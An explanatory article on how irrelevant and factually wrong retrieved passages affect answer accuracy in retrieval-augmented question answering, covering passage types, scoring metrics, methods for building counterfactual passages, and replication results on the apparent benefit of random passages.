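# Irrelevant and factually wrong passages in retrieval-augmented question answering: their effect on answer accuracy

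## What are irrelevant and erroneous passages, and how are answers scored?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its prompt. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the method in 2020. Developers use it to supply a model with facts that its training data lacked, such as recent events or the contents of a company's own documents. Much of the research concerns open-domain question answering, in which a question can be about anything and the system has to find evidence in a large collection, usually Wikipedia.

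Some of the passages a search returns have nothing to do with the question, some are on topic but lack the answer, and a few state a wrong answer. Researchers call such passages retrieval noise, and they measure its effect by counting how many fewer questions a model answers correctly when noise is added to the prompt. The drop depends heavily on how an experiment defines noise and scores answers.

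### From question to answer

Take the question "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" The correct answer is Jørn Utzon, a Danish architect. A typical system for finding it is the one that Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, used. They took a copy of English Wikipedia from December 2018, cut every article into passages of 100 words, and ended up with about 21 million passages. A program called a retriever (theirs was Contriever) turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the question. The score of a passage *d* for a question *q* is then the dot product of the two vectors:

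$$s(q,d) = \vec{q} \cdot \vec{d}$$

The *k* highest-scoring passages go into the prompt, where *k* is often five or ten. Retrievers of this kind are called dense. Older retrievers, of which BM25 is the best known, score passages by the words they share with the question.

The language model, called the reader, receives a prompt consisting of an instruction, the passages and the question, in that order. Cuconasu and colleagues instructed their readers to extract an answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) from the passages, and to write "NO-RES" if no passage contained an answer.

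A reader can also answer without any passage, from facts it learned in training. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) calls these facts parametric knowledge, because the model stores them in its parameters. Most large models can probably name Utzon unaided, but they do worse on obscure subjects. In that paper's test, the largest model, a version of GPT-3, correctly answered 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects.

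### Why similarity ranks neither truth nor usefulness

Training pushes a question's vector towards the vectors of passages that answer it, so passages with answers tend to score well. But the dot product doesn't measure whether a passage is true. A passage that names the wrong architect shares almost every word with one that names the right architect, so the two will have very similar scores.

Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile*, tested how well retrieval models separate true statements from near-copies with a factual error. Each test item was a statement with four possible continuations, one true and three with a small factual change. Retrievers typically gave the true continuation the highest score 25–35% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The language models from which these retrievers were made managed 60–70%. The comparison is a little unfair because retrievers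 are trained to match questions to passages, not to complete statements, but that doesn't easily explain scores so close to chance. The researchers then added 996 continuations from other items. The best retriever's accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%, which they interpreted as sensitivity to the number of distractors. The figures also suggest that this retriever had much more trouble with near-copies than with unrelated text, since in four out of five cases where the true continuation had outscored its three near-copies, it outscored the 996 others as well.

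Similarity is also a poor guide to usefulness. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, wrote two passages for each of 250 questions. One repeated the name of the question's subject at the start but lacked the answer. The other contained the answer between two sets of four unrelated sentences. Eight retrieval models scored the passage with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the pairs, which were meant to be hard. When the two passages differed only in whether the opening sentence contained the answer, the stronger retrievers scored the one with the answer higher, though Contriever, which had no training on real questions, did not. An answer can therefore raise a passage's score, but a short text, an exact match of names and an early mention usually have more effect.

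Retrievers can also be biased by what they learned in training, since most start out as language models. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they named. The more probable the usual answer was under the underlying language model, the higher the retriever scored the sentence naming it relative to the other. Across eight retrievers, the correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.52. It stayed positive, at 0.13 to 0.30, even when the sentence with the expected answer was about a different relation. A sentence that merely mentions Utzon in connection with the Sydney Opera House can therefore gain an advantage over one about who designed it. These correlations are modest and were measured on short template sentences, but they suggest that when a fact has changed since training, the retriever will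 tend to rank passages with the old answer higher.

### Four kinds of passage

A golden passage contains the correct answer and supports it, such as "The Danish architect Jørn Utzon won the design competition for the Sydney Opera House in January 1957."

A random passage is about an unrelated subject: "Atlantic puffins lay a single egg each year, usually in a burrow on a grassy sea cliff."

A distracting passage is related to the question's topic but doesn't contain the answer. An example is "The Sydney Opera House opened in October 1973. More than a million tiles cover its roof." Irrelevant passages are either random or distracting.

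An erroneous passage is on topic but states a wrong answer, such as "The Finnish-American architect Eero Saarinen won the design competition for the Sydney Opera House in January 1957." Experimenters often make erroneous passages this way, by replacing the correct answer in the golden passage, here Utzon, with a wrong one.

A passage can contain the correct answer without supporting it, as "Jørn Utzon was born in Copenhagen in 1918" does. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) gives real cases, such as a passage about René Descartes's birthplace in response to a question about who developed the XY coordinate plane. Several experiments still treat any retrieved passage that contains the answer string as golden, because a string is easier for a program to check than support. Some of their golden passages must therefore contain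 the answer without supporting it.

A distracting passage can offer a wrong answer even when everything in it is true. Cuconasu and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse and a passage about the colour of his first wife Joséphine's horse. A reader that copies the colour from that passage will be wrong. An erroneous passage, by contrast, gives a false answer to the question asked.

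Research groups have not agreed on names for these passages. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces RAG-Bench, a test set with three types of noise. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoiserBench, which has seven types, including four outside the scheme above, such as spelling errors and strings of words that form no sentence. *ACoRN* (Kim, Jung and Lee, 2025), which trains a small model to summarise passages before the reader receives them, uses two types. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies how confident readers are in their answers, uses three.

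| Source | Golden | Random | Distracting | Erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuconasu and colleagues | gold | random | distracting | (none) |
| Fang and colleagues, RAG-Bench | golden retrieval context | irrelevant retrieval noise | relevant retrieval noise | counterfactual retrieval noise |
| Wu and colleagues, NoiserBench | golden context | semantic noise | supportive noise | counterfactual noise |
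| Kim and colleagues | evidential documents | (none) | irrelevant documents | factual error documents |
| Liu and colleagues | gold | irrelevant | relevant | counterfactual |

"Irrelevant" is the term most likely to be misread. ACoRN uses it for passages that have a high relevance score but lack the answer, while RAG-Bench calls such passages "relevant". Comparing the two papers' figures for "irrelevant" noise therefore means comparing distracting passages with random ones. "Relevant" is also ambiguous, since Cuconasu and colleagues use it for passages that contain the answer.

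### The questions

Four sets of questions recur in this research. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google Search. For the open-domain version, Lee and colleagues kept only questions with answers of five tokens or fewer and discarded the accompanying documents. TriviaQA collects trivia questions from the web. Their writers already knew the answers, so they tended to put hints in the wording. WebQuestions, or WebQ, draws its questions from Google's search suggestions and its answers from the database Freebase. *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from entries in the database Wikidata. It deliberately includes many subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few visitors.

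PopQA therefore depends most on retrieval. Models can answer more of the questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA from parametric knowledge, and on these datasets an erroneous passage may contradict something the model would otherwise have got right.

### How answers are scored

Each question comes with one or more reference answers. Before comparing anything, the scoring program normalises both the output and the references: it puts them in lower case and strips out punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Write norm(·) for this step, *â* for the reader's output and *A* for the set of reference answers. Exact match (EM) is then

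$$\text{EM} = 1 \text{ if } \text{norm}(\hat{a}) = \text{norm}(a) \text{ for some } a \in A, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A system's EM is its average score over all questions, as a percentage. Normalisation removes only superficial differences between an answer and the reference. In *Quasar* (2017), an earlier question-answering dataset, human testers lost marks for entering "0" where the reference was "zero".

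Token F1 gives partial credit. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, defined it by treating output and reference as bags of words. Precision *P* is the share of the output's words that occur in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Where a question has several references, the best score counts.

Answer containment is looser than EM. It gives 1 if some normalised reference appears anywhere inside the normalised output:

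$$\text{containment} = 1 \text{ if } \text{norm}(a) \subseteq \text{norm}(\hat{a}) \text{ for some } a \in A, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the only reference is "Jørn Utzon". Three outputs that any person would accept come out as follows.

| Output | EM | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jørn Utzon." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Utzon" | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| "The Danish architect Jørn Utzon designed it" | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

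The second output has perfect precision and a recall of one half. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) note the same failure in *The Powerless Noise*, a re-run of the experiments of Cuconasu and colleagues, when the output is "Roosevelt" and the reference is "President Roosevelt". In the third, normalisation removes "The" and leaves six words, two of which match. Containment can also be too generous. An output of "Jørn Utzon or Eero Saarinen" scores 1, and a reader may well produce such an answer when its prompt contains both a golden and an erroneous passage.

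Because of these differences, absolute accuracy figures from different papers are seldom comparable. Fang et al. and Kim et al. report EM and F1, while Cuconasu et al. and Mazuryk et al. report containment, which they call "accuracy". NoiserBench uses multiple-choice questions, in which the reader model chooses among the correct answer, two wrong ones and "Uncertain".

### What the noisy result is compared with

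In the no-retrieval baseline, the reader model gets only the question, so its score reflects the knowledge stored in its parameters. In the golden-only baseline, it gets the question and only the golden passages, so its score shows how well it answers when retrieval is perfect. The test condition keeps the golden passages and adds irrelevant or erroneous ones.

On NoiserBench, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose the correct option for 51.58% of questions without passages and 86.57% with golden passages, averaged over seven datasets. The harm from noise is the drop from 86.57%, in percentage points. Retrieval still helps if accuracy stays above 51.58%, but below that the model would do better without it.

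Accuracy can be low even when a model receives only golden passages. On RAG-Bench, six models without special training scored between 47.07% and 60.50% EM with the answer in the prompt. Fine-tuning one of them, LLaMA2 7B, on golden passages raised its score from 51.80% to 74.03%, so much of its shortfall had to do with how it used the passage and worded its answer.

Adding noise makes the prompt longer and can move the golden passage further from the question. Mazuryk and colleagues, following the original design, test three positions for the golden passage (far from the question, in the middle, and next to it), while Liu and colleagues shuffle the order. Random passages help control for length. If random and distracting passages of equal length and number reduce accuracy by different amounts, length cannot explain the difference.

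Baseline labels can also be misleading. One chart of RAG-Bench results labels the no-retrieval baseline "No Noise", which most people would take to mean golden passages only. Baselines also do not always cover the same questions. In *ACoRN*, the reader scored 19.94% EM on Natural Questions without retrieval and 51.94% with a summary of one golden passage. The first figure covers all 3,610 test questions, while the second covers only the 1,417 for which the researchers could assemble every type of passage, which means that the retriever had already found the answer. Some of the 32-point gap is probably due to those questions being easier.

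## How are the two kinds of passage made for an experiment?

Researchers can collect irrelevant passages from ordinary search results, because retrievers return plenty of them. Collecting factually wrong passages this way would require fact-checking everything the retriever found, so researchers usually make their own. They either change the answer in a golden passage or ask a language model to write a false one. Some of these methods leave obvious traces in the passages, so tests that use them may make reader models look more robust than they are.

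### Irrelevant passages

The simplest way to make irrelevant passages is to draw them at random from the corpus. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Guo and Ni, 2025) gave its reader models three such passages per question. In a corpus the size of Wikipedia, a random passage is very unlikely to be about the question's subject.

For RAG-Bench, Fang and colleagues took a random passage from the search results for a different question. Such a passage is as off topic as a random stretch of Wikipedia, but it probably contains more names and dates because a retriever selected it for some question. Wu and colleagues used a second embedding model to measure how similar Wikipedia passages were to the question, then filtered them with a threshold of 0.3, presumably treating those below it as off topic.

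Experimenters get a distracting passage by going down the ranking until they find one that lacks the answer string. Fang and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question and took the highest-ranked one without the answer. Kim and colleagues took theirs from the top five. Such passages are common even at the top of the ranking. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found the answer string in the top-ranked passage for only 50.1% of Natural Questions items and 61.2% of TriviaQA items.

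### Swapping the answer

Most erroneous passages come from entity substitution, which *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) calls the most popular way to test systems on conflicting knowledge. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, set out the procedure. It starts from a question *q*, its answer *a* and a passage *c* that contains the answer, and produces a new triple:

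$$(q, a, c) \rightarrow (q, a', c')$$

Here *a′* is the substitute and *c′* is the passage with every occurrence of *a* replaced by *a′*. A program first discards any question whose answer is not one of five types of named entity (person, date, number, organisation or location). In one example, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917.

The experimenter still has to choose the substitute. Longpre and colleagues illustrate the options with a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. They can replace him with a random answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as Mary Quant, or with an answer of a different type, such as the United Nations, which is meant to produce nonsense. They can also use a person of a chosen popularity from Wikidata. An alias such as "Simon Peter" leaves the passage true, so it serves as a control.

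They then graded 80 to 100 Natural Questions examples of each kind themselves. They judged 98% of the original passages fluent, and also 98% of those given a substitute answer chosen by popularity. The figure was 84% for passages given a same-type answer from the dataset and 16% for those given an answer of another type. The answer a grader marked in the passage matched the expected one in 91% of the originals, 82% of the passages with a dataset answer and 87% of those with a popularity-based one. So some substituted passages don't clearly state the wrong answer they are meant to contain.

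The substitute's plausibility can also matter. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) compared random substitutes with valid alternative answers. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the two had similar effects. On SituatedQA, where the right answer depends on the time or place, the reader model answered with the substitute more often when it was a valid alternative.

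Later test sets vary the recipe:

- **RAG-Bench.** Fang and colleagues start with two golden passages for each question, pick one at random and replace its answer with a wrong entity. The other stays golden.
- **ACoRN.** Kim and colleagues hide the answer in a golden passage and let RoBERTa-large, a language model trained to fill in missing words, supply another entity. With *N* golden passages among the five retrieved, their training recipe gives each a probability of 1/(*N*+1) of being the one altered, and the same probability that none is. With two golden passages, a third of the questions therefore get no erroneous passage.
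- **ConFiQA.** Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, start from facts in Wikidata, such as Bobby Moore's British citizenship. GPT-4 writes a true description containing the fact, and a program then replaces the answer, including its aliases and word forms, with an entity of the same type. Moore becomes "a renowned American former" footballer. They wrote the true version first because a model asked for a false one might ignore or contradict the false fact.

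ConFiQA differs from the other two in ways that affect how its numbers should be read. Bi and colleagues chose popular subjects so that models would have firm knowledge for the passage to contradict, which gives a model the best chance of noticing the error. ConFiQA also has no separate golden passage. Bi and colleagues count the false answer as correct because they want to know whether a model follows its context. Tang and colleagues use the same passages as noise, so they count following the passage as a failure.

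ConFiQA's false passages also cannot all go into one searchable collection without contradictions. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) checked 1,000 ConFiQA questions that need several facts, counting two different values for the same entity and relation as a contradiction. At most 356 of the questions could use their false version without creating one. If more are included, a system may fail because the passages contradict each other, regardless of how it handles any single false fact.

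### Writing a false passage from scratch

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that replacing words produces incoherent passages, such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. when given this passage, perhaps partly because of the monument.

Their alternative takes four steps:

1. The model answers the question without passages and explains its answer.
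2. A program picks a different answer of the same type, and ChatGPT writes a passage supporting it.
3. A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another (entailment), checks that each passage supports its answer. In a manual check of 200 cases it was right 99% of the time.
4. The researchers drop the question if the model changes its answer when shown its own explanation.

The resulting passages include supposed evidence for their false claims. One describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the "official government website" as proof, and adds that the city has a royal palace and is the seat of government.

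These passages contradict the model's own answer, so they can be true when that answer is false. When asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, for example, one model named Martin Ransohoff, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger. The example that Xie and colleagues use to explain their method has the same problem. They treat Demis Hassabis as the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Jeff Dean as the made-up alternative, but Wu and colleagues give Dean as the true answer to the same question.

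For NoiserBench, Wu and colleagues took wrong answers from entities that Google returned for the right one. They then asked ChatGPT for up to 50 words of evidence, telling it to make the evidence realistic and to ignore whether the answer was correct. An entailment model compared passage and answer, and they kept only items that met the condition

$$P(\text{passage entails answer}) \geq 0.8.$$

The check removes passages that don't state the wrong answer, because entity substitution alone can't guarantee that they will. It doesn't test plausibility, so "Lyon is the capital of France", an example from the paper's prompt, would easily pass.

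### One golden passage, four false versions

The table shows each recipe applied by hand to the same golden passage, which answers the question "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" The false versions are illustrations and don't come from the datasets. RoBERTa might well choose a different name.

| Recipe | Passage | Leftover clues | Case for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (golden) | Danish architect Jørn Utzon won the design competition for the Sydney Opera House in January 1957. Utzon resigned from the project in 1966. | | |
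| Random person, exact string replaced | Danish architect Mary Quant won the design competition for the Sydney Opera House in January 1957. Utzon resigned from the project in 1966. | Quant was a British fashion designer, and "Utzon" is still there | One mention |
| Gap filled by RoBERTa (ACoRN) | Danish architect Arne Jacobsen won the design competition for the Sydney Opera House in January 1957. Utzon resigned from the project in 1966. | "Utzon" is still there, but Jacobsen was a Danish architect | One mention |
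| All forms of the name replaced (ConFiQA) | Danish architect Eero Saarinen won the design competition for the Sydney Opera House in January 1957. Saarinen resigned from the project in 1966. | Saarinen was Finnish-American and died in 1961 | Two mentions |
| Written by a model (NoiserBench) | Eero Saarinen designed the Sydney Opera House. His scheme of concrete shells won the 1957 competition, and the building's official history credits the Finnish-American architect with the entire design. | None in the text itself | Direct statement, a reason and an invented source |

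In the second and third rows, a reader could recover the right answer from the passage's last sentence. If it does, its correct answer reflects a careless substitution rather than an ability to resist false information. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, describe this kind of flaw in a set of 99,094 substituted passages. Their substitution program doesn't update pronouns or abbreviated names. It also changes the birthplace of the actor David Soul from Chicago to "Amritsar, Illinois", in a passage that also mentions the Amritsar White Sox.

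An AI agent did nearly all the work on that dataset, and its quality checks are weaker than they look. All 200 audited passages passed, but the audit covered only the items built from SQuAD and tested only things like whether the old name was gone and the new one was present. In one of the paper's three printed examples, from the TriviaQA half, the altered passage should falsely say that the rufiyaa is the currency of Sri Lanka, but it still names the Maldives. That may be a mistake in the table, but the audit would not have caught a real failure in that half.

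Entity substitution is better for isolating the effect of a wrong fact. The golden and erroneous passages have nearly the same length and wording, so a difference in accuracy is due to the changed name and whatever incoherence it causes. A model-written passage may also differ from the golden one in style, length and number of mentions. If it does more damage, as Xie and colleagues' comparison suggests, it is hard to tell which of these differences is responsible. However, model-written passages are probably closer to a persuasive false web page.

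### Which questions survive

Each method requires certain passages for every question, so researchers exclude questions that lack them. For RAG-Bench, Fang and colleagues kept only questions with at least two golden passages among the ten retrieved. For the tests that compare types of noise, Kim and colleagues needed a golden, a distracting and an erroneous passage for the same question, all from the top five.

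| Test set | Questions | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Bench, Natural Questions | 3,610 | 1,833 | 51% |
| RAG-Bench, TriviaQA | 11,313 | 7,010 | 62% |
| RAG-Bench, WebQuestions | 2,032 | 1,057 | 52% |
| ACoRN, Natural Questions | 3,610 | 1,417 | 39% |
| ACoRN, TriviaQA | 11,313 | 2,966 | 26% |
| ACoRN, PopQA | 1,399 | 413 | 30% |

Fang and colleagues then drew 1,000 questions at random from each of their three sets.

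Failed searches explain only some of the questions missing from ACoRN's test. Wang and colleagues, using the same type of retriever, found the answer string in the top five passages for 74.1% of Natural Questions items. At that rate, about 2,700 of the 3,610 questions would have had at least one golden passage, and ACoRN's test keeps roughly half of those. Some must have been excluded because they had only one golden passage, which left none to alter. Others were probably excluded because the random draw altered none of their golden passages. Questions whose five passages all contained the answer must also have been excluded, since they had no distracting passage. This last condition may be why TriviaQA, where the top five contained the answer even more often (77.8%), has the lowest share in the table.

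Both filters therefore favour questions that search handles well. Subjects with several matching passages tend to be better covered on Wikipedia, and so probably in a model's training data. That should raise accuracy in every condition, including the no-retrieval baseline, and give the model some knowledge from training to weigh against a wrong passage, so the measured damage may be smaller than it would be for obscure subjects. The tests also can't measure the effect of noise when search finds no golden passage, which happens for about a quarter of Natural Questions items according to Wang and colleagues' figures.

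Comparing types of noise within one test set is more reliable because each condition uses the same questions, but small samples still make the results less precise. With 413 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, though the margin for the difference between two conditions on the same questions is usually narrower.

Entity substitution also restricts the kinds of answers a test can include. Ju and colleagues lost 43.3% of their 174,640 candidate questions, and 64% of those were lost because the answer matched no named entity. This mostly removes answers that are descriptions, common nouns, or yes or no. NoiserBench includes some yes-or-no questions because its false passages don't depend on replacing a name. However, ChatGPT removed questions that were ambiguous or hard to assess, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand. Real users ask many ambiguous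 questions, so this filtering makes the test cleaner but less realistic.

### When the answer string misleads

RAG-Bench and ACoRN both count a passage as golden if it contains the answer string. Kim's (2025) master's thesis on ACoRN, *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, states that such a passage counts even if it doesn't provide correct evidence for the answer. The rule usually works, but it can fail in two ways.

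A passage can contain the answer string by accident, as the sentence about Utzon's birth in Copenhagen does. This presumably happens more often with short answers, such as a year or a number. A passage wrongly labelled golden lowers the golden-only baseline, because the reader model has to answer from its own knowledge.

Entity substitution then adds a second error. Replacing the name produces "Eero Saarinen was born in Copenhagen in 1918", which is false but doesn't give a wrong answer to the question. The passage is labelled erroneous, but for the reader it is closer to a distracting one. Such items probably make erroneous passages look less harmful than they are.

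A passage can also support the answer without containing the answer string. If the only reference answer is "Saint Peter", a passage that puts Simon Peter at the gates of heaven counts as noise, although it answers the question. This error is especially likely with distracting passages, because each is the highest-ranked passage without the string, and a passage that gives the answer in other words is likely to rank high. Some distracting passages will then help the model, which makes them look less harmful as a group than they are. A longer list of aliases reduces the problem but can't cover every paraphrase.

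String matching is even less reliable for questions that require several facts. To find the head of state of Bobby Moore's country, a reader needs one passage about Moore's citizenship and another about the United Kingdom. The passage about Moore is essential, but it may not name Charles III, so a string match would label it noise. Wang and colleagues note that answers in HotpotQA, a dataset of such questions, don't always appear in the supporting documents. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that for these questions their method would have to use supporting facts, which training data often doesn't identify.

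An entailment check addresses both failures more directly because it tests whether a passage supports the answer, not whether the two share a string. It has to be applied to the supposedly irrelevant passages as well as the golden ones, or a passage that paraphrases the answer will still be counted as irrelevant. For questions that need several facts, the check would also have to consider the passages together, because the answer may not follow from any single passage.

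## How much do irrelevant passages lower accuracy?

Adding one strongly distracting passage to a golden passage lowers the accuracy of open models from 2024 by about 6 to 11 points, counting an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. Adding 14 random passages lowers the accuracy of models of the same generation by about 0 to 3 points, provided the prompt lets them answer normally. Researchers took two years to reach the second figure because an experiment from early 2024 had suggested that random passages raise accuracy.

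### Copied and invented answers

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, tested Llama 2 13B on five question sets, four of which need several facts per question. They gave the model one passage per search and compared its accuracy with its accuracy without retrieval. A random passage from another question's search results lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on average. The prompt contained no passage with the answer, so the drop came from questions the model could otherwise answer from what it learned in training.

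The researchers then read 240 cases in which the model was right without a passage and wrong with one. For example, when asked who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, the model correctly named Steve Burton without a passage, but answered incorrectly when given one about Jason Gerhardt, who played a different character. On Natural Questions, the model's wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of the errors with low-ranked search results (from around rank nine) and in 37% of the errors with random passages. Copying therefore explains most of the damage from passages on the topic. With random passages, the model more often gave a wrong name that the passage didn't contain, which is harder to explain. The researchers examined only 40 cases per condition, but a gap of 40 points is too wide to be chance.

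On questions that need several steps, the passage could also lead the model to break the question down wrongly. One question in the StrategyQA dataset, for example, is whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. With low-ranked passages, 77% of the model's errors on this dataset were in the sub-questions it wrote, before it answered any of them.

### An apparent gain from random passages

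Cuconasu and colleagues tested four models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, giving them the golden passage for each question along with up to 18 others. Mazuryk and colleagues later repeated the experiment with two of the models, Llama 2 7B and MPT 7B, and got almost the same numbers for Llama 2. The table gives their results for Llama 2 as the percentage of responses that contained a correct answer. With the golden passage alone, it scored 56.5%. "Near" means the golden passage comes last, right before the question, and "far" means it comes first.

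| Passages added | Distracting, near | Distracting, middle | Distracting, far | Random, near | Random, middle | Random, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8 | – | 45.9 | 48.8 | – | 46.9 |
| 4 | 37.8 | 28.4 | 27.5 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 30.8 |
| 14 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 25.9 | 58.7 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| 18 | 37.9 | 18.0 | 23.6 | 56.2 | 29.9 | 34.7 |

A single distracting passage lowers Llama 2's accuracy from 56.5% to 42.8%, even when the golden passage is next to the question. With eighteen distracting passages around a golden passage in the middle, accuracy falls to 18.0%, still above the 11.2% that Cuconasu and colleagues measured without retrieval. They also tested distracting passages from ADORE, a retriever trained to reject near misses. These did slightly more harm, with one passage lowering accuracy to 40.7%.

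Random passages had a different effect. In the near position, the first one lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, but accuracy recovered as more were added, and with 14 the model scored 2.2 points above the golden-only baseline. In the middle and far positions, random passages lowered accuracy at every count. Among the other models, MPT gained accuracy in all three positions, Phi-2 gained slightly with one or two random passages in the near position, and Falcon lost accuracy throughout.

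The "up to 35%" gain that Cuconasu and colleagues reported is a relative figure from another condition, in which Llama 2 received the top four search results, whether or not they contained the answer. Placing 15 random Wikipedia passages before those results raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, or 6.6 points. Accuracy was higher still when the added text was Reddit posts (27.9%) or strings of random words (26.3%). If random words help as much as prose, the benefit can't come from what the passages state.

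Cuconasu and colleagues suspected that random passages affect accuracy through the attention mechanism, which sets how much weight a model gives each part of its prompt. They measured the entropy of the attention scores, which is low when attention falls on a few tokens and high when it spreads out, and found it three times as high with random passages. Earlier work had linked very low entropy to degenerate output, but Cuconasu and colleagues left the cause open.

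### How the prompt produced the gain

Degenerate output was part of the problem, but Mazuryk and colleagues traced it to the experiment's settings. The original researchers had fed models the prompt as raw text, without the chat template, the special markers that show a chat-tuned model where the user's message begins and ends. They had also stopped every output after 15 tokens, and their instruction set the five-token limit and let the model abstain with NO-RES. Mazuryk and colleagues changed these settings one after another, always with the golden passage in the near position.

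The effect of each change is clearest in Llama 3 8B. Under the original settings, it scored 14.6% with the golden passage alone and 67.9% with 14 random passages added. With only the golden passage, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a repeat of the instruction, and 98.5% of those counted as wrong. Placeholders therefore account for about 72 of the 85 percentage points of wrong answers. Most of them presumably disappeared when the prompt got longer.

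The chat template reversed the pattern. Llama 3 scored 67.5% with the golden passage alone and 35.2% with 14 random passages. With the template, it began to answer in full sentences, which the 15-token cap cut off. A typical output began "The answer can be found in Document", gave the document's number and title, and ended before the answer. These truncated outputs made up 46.0% of the errors with the golden passage alone and 73.6% with 14 random passages. Raising the cap to 100 tokens increased the two scores to 77.7% and 80.8%.

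Without the five-token limit and the NO-RES option, accuracy was 87.0% with the golden passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages. The measured effect of noise, for the same model and kind of passages, therefore went from a gain of 53 points to a loss of 32, then a gain of 3, and finally a loss of 2.

The NO-RES option harmed Llama 2 most. With the template and the 100-token cap, adding 14 random passages still seemed to help that model, raising its accuracy from 54.7% to 68.9%. But 51.7% of its wrong outputs with the golden passage alone contained NO-RES, even though that passage included the answer. Some outputs gave both an attempted answer and NO-RES. Asked who the yellow rose of Texas is named after, one model wrote "Emily Morgan" and then NO-RES. Containment scored this as wrong because the reference was Emily D. West, but the answer was defensible, since the golden passage gives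 Emily Morgan as her other name.

| Model | Original settings, golden only | Original settings, 14 random added | Revised settings, golden only | Revised settings, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

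Under the revised settings, all five models lose between 0.2 and 2.6 points. Three of them had also lost accuracy under the original settings. For Llama 3, the golden-only scores rise far more than the noisy ones, as we would expect if the original settings lowered the baseline's accuracy and random passages only offset that loss.

The result still depends somewhat on the instruction's wording. A second new instruction told the models to say they were unsure when they didn't know the answer. With it, all five models scored 3 to 11 points lower on the golden passage alone. Adding 14 random passages then raised Qwen2.5's score by 2.2 points and lowered Llama 2's by 5.0. Part of the general rise probably comes from containment scoring, because a 100-token output has more chances to include the reference answer.

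Mazuryk and colleagues conclude, less convincingly, that the gain persists without the 4-bit compression that the original researchers applied to each model's parameters. That holds for MPT, whose accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 28% with six random passages. But Llama 2 at full precision scored 60.9% with the golden passage alone and at most 53.6% with random ones added in that comparison, and its accuracy did not change in the run shown in the table. Compression may therefore have contributed to Llama 2's small gain.

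They applied the revised settings only to random passages. Their figures for distracting passages, including the fall in accuracy from 56.5% to 42.8%, come from the original prompt and its 15-token cap, so those figures may overstate or understate the loss. Accurate estimates require experiments with newer models and better prompts.

### Sorting passages by similarity

Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) also did not find the gain in an earlier test, reported in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*. They used ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several short answers, and scored each output by the share of those answers it contained. For each question, they ranked the whole collection by similarity, divided the ranking into ten equal bins, and added five passages from one bin to five golden passages.

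Mistral 7B scored 50.7% with the golden passages alone. Adding passages from any of the ten similarity bins lowered accuracy to between 39.7% and 43.5%. The most similar bin gave 40.5% and the least similar 42.3%, with no trend in between. This is good evidence against a general benefit from random passages, but much weaker evidence about the effect of distracting ones. The collection holds about 21 million passages, so even the most similar tenth contains some 2.1 million, and five drawn from it will nearly always be off topic.

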